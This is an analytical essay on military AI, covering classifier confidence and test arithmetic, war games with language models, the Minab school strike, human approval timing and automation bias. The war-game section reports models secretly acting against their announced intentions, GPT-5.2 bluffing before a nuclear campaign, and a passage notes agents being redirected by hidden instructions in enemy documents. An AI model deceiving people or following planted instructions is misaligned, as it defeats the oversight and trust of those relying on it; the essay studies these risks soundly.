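Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the ones people gave to the training examples. This doesn't ensure that the classifier relies on the features that matter. Suppose the engineers photographed their army's own drones at a sunny airfield but took pictures of enemy drones from grainy combat footage. Graininess would then separate friend from enemy about as well as wing shape does, and the classifier might come to depend on it. It would pass a test made from the same pictures, but could label a friendly drone as hostile if a misty evening made its image grainy.

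The confidence score may give no warning of this. A typical classifier produces a raw score for each label. The software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of all the results, so that the final figures add up to 100%. If a weather balloon drifts past the air-defence battery, the raw scores might be 5 for "enemy attack drone", 1 for "friendly drone", 1 for "civilian aircraft" and 0 for "bird". The first label gets about 96%, enough to clear the 95% threshold in the sample order. The percentage only compares the four labels with one another, so a high figure doesn't mean the balloon looks much like a drone.

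Engineers have partial remedies. They can have the software withhold a label when an object is too unlike all the training examples, or train several classifiers and hold fire when they disagree. They can also adjust the scores against fresh data, so that labels scored at 95% are correct 95% of the time, at least in conditions like those of the fresh data. These remedies all work best on oddities similar to the ones the engineers thought of. A stricter filter also rejects some real attack drones that are damaged, repainted or half hidden by smoke.

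### Why war supplies poor data

An army often has to train its software for a war that hasn't happened, against equipment it has rarely seen in combat, whereas a company building a self-driving car can collect data on the roads where the car will drive. Ukraine is the main exception. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of drone video since 2022. That is plenty for learning to recognise Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, but it would be much less useful to a navy that needs to recognise landing ships in the Pacific.

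Even a huge archive of drone footage is skewed, because drones fly more in good weather and crews label only what they find. If a vehicle is hidden so well that nobody notices it, the footage is recorded as showing an empty field. A classifier trained on that archive learns to overlook such vehicles, and a test drawn from the same archive counts the error as a correct answer. Labels based on strike reports can also be wrong, since a crew may mistake a burning decoy for a destroyed tank.

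The enemy can also try to mislead an AI system by hiding vehicles, building decoys, changing how its equipment looks or corrupting the training data. Armies fooled human observers with camouflage and decoys long before AI. But every copy of a classifier has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works against one battery may work along the whole front until engineers retrain the software. Human observers differ more from one another, and some will suspect a decoy if the enemy leaves a row of tanks in plain view.

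### Tests of target recognition

Armed forces publish few results, and the clearest ones predate 2025. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its engineers trained it on data from a sensor used to find a single missile from an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, which seems fair, but an officer looking only at the confidence score would have had no reason to doubt the program's answers.

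Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days improving a system's ability to detect people by having Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. This was one small test of an old system. Current models that can describe a whole scene would probably be better at detecting people under a box, but an enemy would then try other forms of deception.

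Maven is the Pentagon's main system for finding targets in images and other data. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has changed a good deal since, so these figures are out of date. They also count an overlooked tank and a tractor labelled as a tank equally as failures, though the consequences are very different. The analysts got roughly one object in six wrong, so human review doesn't guarantee a correct identification either.

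The more recent evidence comes mostly from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Much of that gain comes from software that follows a target after a person has picked it, so jamming in the last few hundred metres no longer protects the target. Picking the target is harder for software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. This is a developer's estimate, not the result of a controlled trial.

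Neither figure applies directly to the air-defence battery. A drone against an open sky is much easier to see than a tank under netting, so the classifier may well do better than Matviyuk's estimate. But hit rates, the most common figures from the front, do not measure how often the classifier would mistake a friendly drone for an enemy one.

### Language models in war games

The strongest current language models cope with strange objects much better than a narrow classifier. Given a picture of the weather balloon, they can describe it and point out that none of the four labels fits. They have more trouble with open-ended judgment, such as working out what an opponent intends. Agents also read material that an enemy may have written. A hidden instruction in a captured document could redirect an agent, and so can a false story, as in the 2025 cyberattack disguised as a defensive exercise.

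Researchers have tested the judgment of these models mainly through war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control eight imaginary nations, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

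*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers ranking how extreme they were. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

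| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages appear to reflect the highest level of escalation each model reached, so a model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike would also count as having crossed the tactical threshold, even if it had not used a weapon. The last column is based on three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, and Payne attributes both to the accident rule, which raised already extreme choices to the maximum. According to some of the paper's footnotes, however, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

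Even when losing badly, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When they de-escalated, they only reduced the violence.

The most useful result for a commander may be how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the scenario. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games and never won. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75%. A headquarters that had tested the model only in exercises without deadlines might have worried that it was too timid. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

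The games also included successful deception. In one, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns mostly threatening more severe action than it took. Gemini identified the pattern and forecast a conventional mobilisation for the next turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. In another game, Gemini wrote that such empty threats might "mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still forecast only a threat. As with the classifier, forecasts based on past behaviour were good until the behaviour changed, but in the second game Gemini had also described the danger. A commander who read only the forecast would have missed that warning, which is a good reason to ask such a system for its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

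People make this mistake too, and Payne's games had no human players for comparison. Other features of the games make it hard to apply the results to real headquarters. The models played heads of state, with leadership profiles written by Payne, whereas a staff officer would ask a model for advice and could reject it. Nobody could die, and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat concessions as losing moves. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study therefore can't show how likely a military adviser model would be to recommend a nuclear strike. But it is a strong reason to test any such model under several deadlines and several descriptions of the same crisis, because restraint in one setting was weak evidence of restraint in another.

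### The strike on the school in Minab

A system can also fail because its information is outdated, even if it recognises everything it sees. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

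The United States has published no findings, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from unnamed officials. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an initial investigation pointed to the US military and probably to an intelligence error on the target list. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites lawmakers as saying that an officer from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, submitted a report in April. In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that publication would wait until after the midterm elections. On 20 October, Defense Secretary Hegseth told a reporter that the investigation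 was still going on, according to Rupar's (2026) transcript of the exchange.

Their accounts are fairly consistent. The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite pictures showed a painted sports field, blue and pink walls and three public entrances. Central Command received Defense Intelligence Agency coding that still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes years earlier. But the note was in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of American press reports.

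Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were built into the platform the military uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In command-and-control terms, the strike was timely but relied on information that was no longer relevant. A perfect classifier given a picture from 2012 would have placed the building inside a military base, because the picture showed it there.

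AI's role is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in the Maven system that Palantir supplies, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to CCTV, Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

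None of these reports shows that an AI model proposed, ranked or checked the school as a target. The wrong label was already in the military's data, and officers working through an ordinary target list could have made the same mistake. AI may have contributed by producing targets faster than anyone could re-examine them, but that is a guess until the Pentagon releases its evidence.

If the reports of confusion over Maven are right, some users were relying on a check that the supplier says it never agreed to provide. A commander can guard against this before a war by asking for a written list of the checks the software performs, then planting errors to see whether it catches them. For example, the staff could enter a target that newer pictures show is now a clinic.

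Software might be quite good at this work. Current image models can recognise a painted sports field, and comparing the date on a target file with the date of the newest picture needs no AI. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But commanders had apparently bypassed the warnings they already had, so another warning will help only if somebody has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead.

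The military has also been slow to learn from the mistake. Cohen's sources said Central Command shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while its commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. As of early July, the Pentagon hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

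### What testing can establish about rare failures

Testing Maven by itself would not have corrected a label in someone else's database. Even with good, current data, a commander who wants to know how often a classifier fails needs many tests. In the mass-raid example, ruling out a wrong-shot rate of 2.7% took about 110 flights without a wrong shot, and ruling out rarer failures takes far more.

If a machine fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need to see no failures in enough trials that this chance is at most 5%. For small *p*, that takes roughly 3/*p* trials.

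| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A test plan that allows one failure needs more trials, 473 for the 1-in-100 claim. Even a machine that fails half as often as the claim allows, once in 200 trials on average, has only about a 22% chance of passing the stricter test of 299 trials without a failure.

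The same arithmetic applies to the war games. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out nuclear war, but it played a leader only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Even if those 14 were a fair sample of crises, a model that reached all-out nuclear war 19% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 14 tries.

The failure rate a commander can accept depends on how often the system could fail. If 40 friendly or civilian aircraft pass an air-defence battery each day and its firing mode is always on, a wrong-shot rate of 1 in 1,000 means it shoots at one of them every 25 days on average. To be 95% confident of an average of no more than one such shot a year, testers would need about 43,700 flights without an error. No army will fly that many for one battery, so most of the trials would have to be simulated. Simulated flights cost less, but if the simulator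 draws mist unrealistically, every simulated flight with mist will have the same flaw.

Real flights can also mislead testers if they are too alike. Suppose testers make 300 flights, with 100 in sunshine, 100 in rain and 100 in snow, and the gun never fires at the wrong aircraft. They have good evidence about those kinds of weather, but they have sampled only three. Even if they had picked the three at random, the result would be compatible with a classifier that fails in up to 63% of all kinds of weather. Testers therefore often learn more by spreading their flights across many conditions, with only a few in each.

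An enemy is a more serious problem for the calculation. The formula assumes that the battery will meet the same mix of cases it was tested on, but an enemy looks for the case it handles worst and repeats it. A weakness that appears once in 10,000 ordinary flights may appear every night after the enemy finds it. Armed forces can hire a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to look for weaknesses first. If a skilled team finds nothing in a month, the commander learns that the classifier is hard to fool with that much skill and time. That is useful to know, but it can't be converted into a failure rate, and the enemy may have longer than a month.

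Software updates also make earlier test results less reliable. A classifier retrained to recognise a new drone may do worse on an old one, so testers have to repeat at least part of their work. This is why the sample order expires whenever the software changes. Armies that update their drones every few weeks can't run 3,000 trials each time, so they have to choose between newer software and better-tested software.

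Testing is more useful for finding common failures, comparing two versions of the software under the same conditions and showing where performance starts to drop. A commander can use those results to limit the machine's opportunities to make rare mistakes. Suppose the battery uses its firing mode only at night in closed airspace, and a friendly or civilian aircraft strays in about once every ten nights. Then even a wrong-shot rate of 1 in 100, which 299 test flights without a wrong shot can support, would mean about one wrong shot in 1,000 nights. An aircraft that strays into closed airspace at night is probably lost or damaged, and its identification signal may be off, so the testers would need to include flights like that among the 299.

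## Whether combat moves too fast for human approval

Requiring an officer to approve every shot can guard against classifier errors that nobody has tested for, but only if the officer has time to check each target. Supporters of wide delegation argue that combat often leaves too little time for this, which is true when defending against some weapons.

### The case for firing without approval

A fast missile may leave a defender only seconds to respond. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and an enemy can send more targets than the defenders have people to review. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and that frontline units have 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have. Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that searches drone and camera video, can identify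 up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour, day and night, and people still have to validate them.

The best example in The Cipher Brief's article is the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass raid, requiring approval can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting such a machine act within preset rules.

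The argument is mainly about shooting down incoming weapons. The same article argues that people should remain "the real bottleneck" in slower decisions with greater political or ethical weight.

### A time budget for the battery

Whether the air-defence battery's officer has time to approve a shot is a matter of arithmetic:

**Time left for the officer** = (distance at detection − distance by which the gun must hit) ÷ closing speed − sensing time − communication time − firing time

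The numbers here are illustrative. The radar detects an object 6 km away, and the gun must hit it at least 1 km out to keep the wreckage off the power station, so the object has 5 km to cross. The radar and camera need 8 seconds to track and classify it. Sending the label to the officer and the approval back to the gun takes 2 seconds. Aiming, firing and the flight of the shells take 5 seconds.

| Threat | Closing speed | Time to cross 5 km | Sensing, communication and firing | Left for the officer |
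|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 100 s | 15 s | 85 s |
| Jet-powered drone | 150 m/s | 33 s | 15 s | 18 s |
| Missile | 350 m/s | 14 s | 15 s | None |

If the officer needs 10 seconds to study the camera picture and decide, a propeller drone leaves time for that and for a telephone call to the helicopter base. A jet-powered drone leaves time to look but probably not to call. Against the missile, the battery runs out of time before the officer can do anything. Automatic firing removes the 2-second communication delay, and the gun hits the missile with about a second to spare. Requiring approval for each shot would therefore leave the station undefended against missiles.

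The time an officer has also depends on factors other than the enemy's speed, some of which the army can change. A radar that detected the missile 5 km farther away would leave the officer almost 14 seconds to decide. An army that buys a short-range radar has therefore partly decided that its officers won't have time to approve shots. Automation doesn't solve the problem above about 385 m/s, because this gun is then too slow even without waiting for an officer.

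### Many drones at once

Now several drones arrive together. The battery has one gun and one officer, who can either spend 10 seconds on each object or inspect the whole group for 15 seconds and approve it at once. Assuming that every shot hits, the battery can stop this many:

| Threat | Officer approves each shot | Officer approves the group | Firing mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drones | 8 | 15 | 18 |
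| Jet-powered drones | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Missiles | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If 40 propeller drones attack, one officer approving each target can stop 8, and the firing mode can stop 18. A second officer would raise the 8 to 16, almost matching the firing mode. At 18, the gun is the limit, so the commander needs another gun more than faster decisions. Approving the whole group at once gets most of the firing mode's benefit, but risks including a helicopter flying nearby.

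Extra officers help much less against jet-powered drones, where a second officer raises the total only from 1 to 2. In this example, the case for delegation depends more on the drones' speed than on their number. Russia already uses jet-powered drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin's estimate that Russia sent 60 to 65 of them against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours.

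### What drones in Ukraine do without an operator

A gun battery's officer can sit near the gun and control it by wire, but most attack drones depend on a radio link, which can be jammed. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards onboard autonomy more than a lack of time for human approval has.

The best-documented form is software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final approach. According to the brigade that flies it, a more capable drone, the Bumblebee, can pick one target out of a whole base, lock on and hit it, with or without a pilot and under jamming, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports.

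A drone that navigates autonomously may still be flying to a target that a person chose. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that these drones can find their way by comparing the ground with stored images. Jamming satellite signals is then less effective against them.

The strongest evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from the attacks found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts said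 that one computer held unencrypted pictures of the terrain, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the final target. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching any tank. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

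The evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. Nvidia confirmed what the computers in the photographs were, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts, and the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna proves that nobody was steering at the end, but that would also be true of a drone on a fixed course. Even if the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and the machine chose only what to hit there. A petrol station doesn't move, so the operators had time to choose a target themselves.

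Other claims have weaker evidence. Kryzhanivska reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't establish that the drones that struck Kyiv selected their own targets. Meduza cites Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine is testing systems that select targets in occupied Crimea. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, concludes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

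Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70% of those the Ukrainian National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a cable is no use to a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres.

When a drone may lose its link to the operator, a commander can allow it to finish an attack on a target the operator has already picked without also allowing it to look for another. The operator chose the original target perhaps a minute before the link failed, and the main danger is that something changes in that minute. If the drone goes on to find a new target, nobody has judged whether it should be attacked.

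### The US Air Force's planning experiments

Planning a strike takes longer than firing a gun, and the US Air Force has been testing how much planning time software can save. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments bring software developers and battle managers together in Las Vegas.

The second round, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one company's solutions, so most of them would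 be of little use when time is short.

The third round, in September 2025, produced the most striking figures. Six companies and a military software team built tools to draft whole plans, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Some problems were ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or diverting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were less familiar, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's results:

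| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share of plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave several reasons for caution about the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified imitations of the real networks, which are classified. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure.

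The comparison also favors the software in two ways. The table compares the best tool with people in general, and the best human team would presumably beat 48% too. The company behind that tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing for it beforehand. The "under 1 minute" figure excludes that work, which somebody would have to repeat whenever the information changed. The simulator could not fully model weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

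None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce a plan that a force can carry out. Still, the gap is large, and today's models are more capable than those of September 2025. The result is good evidence that software can help staff overloaded with unfamiliar information, but weaker evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work.

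It doesn't show that human approval is too slow. If an officer took five minutes to check a plan that software wrote in one, the plan would be ready in six minutes instead of 19. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that the check would be useful.

In May 2026 a larger experiment called MASH linked three steps: recommending what to do about a target, ranking the weapons or other means of doing it, and adding the support each option needs. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but a week later could complete five or six in the same time with the tool. This is one participant's account, and a week of practice may explain some of the gain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force,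 Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said data analysis was still under way and offered only "initial trends".

The latest DASH round took place in July 2026, according to Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force member led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the exercise. This was a useful test because a rule change can make a valid plan forbidden. But the article gives no figures for speed or for the share of workable plans, so outsiders can't tell from it how well the software performed.

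### Targeting in the Iran war

AI-assisted targeting was already routine when the United States went to war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every American combatant command was using the Maven system, and that the Pentagon was making it a permanent programme with stable funding. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said that the military had used a lot of AI decision support in planning strikes on Iran, to help decide what to hit, which weapons to use and how to organise the attacks.

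American forces hit 2,000 targets with AI's help in 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. That average doesn't measure how long people had to decide on each target, because staff can work on many at once and may have prepared some long before the war.

Two thousand targets in four days is few enough for careful review. Giving each target an hour of one person's attention would take 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At the first day's reported rate of roughly 1,000 suggested targets, it would take about 125 people. Many targets need more than an hour and several kinds of specialist, but a command that could fight this war could presumably find a few hundred reviewers. If targets went without proper review, it is more likely that commanders did not assign enough people or wait for them to finish than that combat moved too fast.

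The count also doesn't show what the tempo achieved. Hitting mobile launchers early, before they could fire or drive away, may have saved lives. When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, there is time to get a newer photograph, which was needed for the school at Minab. Without a breakdown of the 2,000 by type, outsiders can't tell how many of the strikes were urgent.

### When another step sets the pace

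Making one step faster helps only as much as that step was delaying the result. In a hypothetical strike on a suspected ammunition depot, sending a drone to confirm what is in the building takes 45 minutes, planning takes 19, legal review takes 30 and the commander's approval takes 26, for a total of two hours. If software cuts planning to one minute, the strike is ready after 102 minutes, only 15% sooner.

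Faster planning can also create a queue. If a legal adviser needs 20 minutes for each plan, a staff that writes three plans an hour keeps one adviser busy. Software that writes 60 an hour leaves 57 waiting after the first hour. The headquarters then has to discard most of them, find more lawyers or shorten the review. Shortening the review would raise the number of strikes by reducing the legal scrutiny each plan gets.

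Some delays occur because operators lack the authority to act, which software can't supply. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation, however quickly the computer proposes one, and can only prepare options for a general. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. A commander can shorten delays in authorization by approving foreseeable cases in advance, which may save more time than better software.

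The Air Force hopes to automate other planning steps, and software could reasonably do some of the checking, such as finding the newest picture of a building. As software takes over these tasks, the time people spend on judgment will make up more of the remaining delay, and pressure to cut that time will grow. Whether that pressure is justified depends on the kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Example | Usual time | What mostly sets the pace |
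|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Shooting down an incoming missile | Seconds to a few minutes | The speed and number of incoming weapons |
| Tactical | Attacking a mobile launcher | Minutes to hours | Finding and confirming the target before it moves |
| Campaign | Adding power stations to the target list | Days or longer | Intelligence, law and political aims |

The argument that combat moves too fast for human approval is strongest for defensive decisions, but even there it fails against slow drones and for well-staffed batteries. For tactical decisions its strength is mixed, because a launcher may escape while someone checks the target, but a wrong identification wastes the strike and may kill bystanders. The argument is very weak for campaign decisions, because a government that takes a week to decide whether to attack a country's power stations gains little from getting the plan 18 minutes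 earlier.

### Haste on both sides

Speed can be dangerous even when every machine works as intended. Project Ploughshares argues that faster targeting raises the risk of accidental escalation, particularly in ambiguous crises, because people have less time to verify what is happening. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that leaders with fast, automated forces will bypass their staffs and find pre-emptive war attractive even when it isn't necessary.

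A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its enemy is about to attack. Striking first would avoid harm *A* if the attack is coming, but would start an unnecessary war, with harm *W*, if it isn't. Considering only these harms, striking first looks better when *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *A*).

Suppose an unnecessary war causes 100 units of harm, and striking first prevents 25 if the enemy is about to attack. The government should then wait unless it is more than 80% sure that an attack is coming. If faster weapons make the first strike more decisive, so that it prevents 100 units, the threshold falls to 50%. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack from the other. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

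Faster defences can have the opposite effect. If automatic guns would stop most of an enemy's first strike, striking first might avoid only 10 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to about 91%. Leaders who trust their defences can wait to find out whether a warning is real. This is less true if the enemy believes those defences would also protect an army that attacks first.

The model is deliberately crude, and there is little real evidence. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive in Payne's simulated crises, but those were games between AI models. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to doubt a false missile warning, and an automatic response would have left him none. No known war has started because two automated forces reacted to each other, though few armies have yet had forces capable of it.

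Competition makes it hard for one side to slow down alone. Project Ploughshares asks whether a faster tempo is always necessary, and quotes the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind". The fear is well founded for a crew with a missile 14 seconds away, but it is a much weaker reason to hurry a retaliatory strike. An army can let a battery shoot down an incoming drone immediately and still require a person to approve an attack on the launch site, which may be in another country. If the launch was an accident, the wait for approval gives both governments time to find out.

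## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Waiting for a person's approval is worthwhile only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Supervisors sometimes accept bad advice and reject good advice. How often they do either depends on the task, their workload and how easily they can check the advice themselves.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to report. If the air-defence battery's screen reads "enemy attack drone" while the camera shows a helicopter, an officer who approves the shot makes an error of commission. If the classifier misses a real attack drone and the officer, who is watching for alerts, misses it too, the officer makes an error of omission. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence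 that it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reviews several explanations for automation bias. People save mental effort when they can, and a bad decision may be easier to live with if a machine shares the blame. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* adds a career motive. A commander who trusts their own judgment and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the software can say they used the most advanced tool available.

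### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, that the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and continued because of an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

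The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports a slightly narrower claim. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and linked it to a military code. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the inquiry concluded that under stress they had fitted the data to the attack they expected.

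Telling crews to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. A better instruction for both would be to check one fact that could prove the classification wrong, such as whether the aircraft is climbing. The two cases can't show which failing is more common, because when a supervisor corrects a machine's mistake, there is no accident to investigate.

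### Watching a machine that is usually right

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

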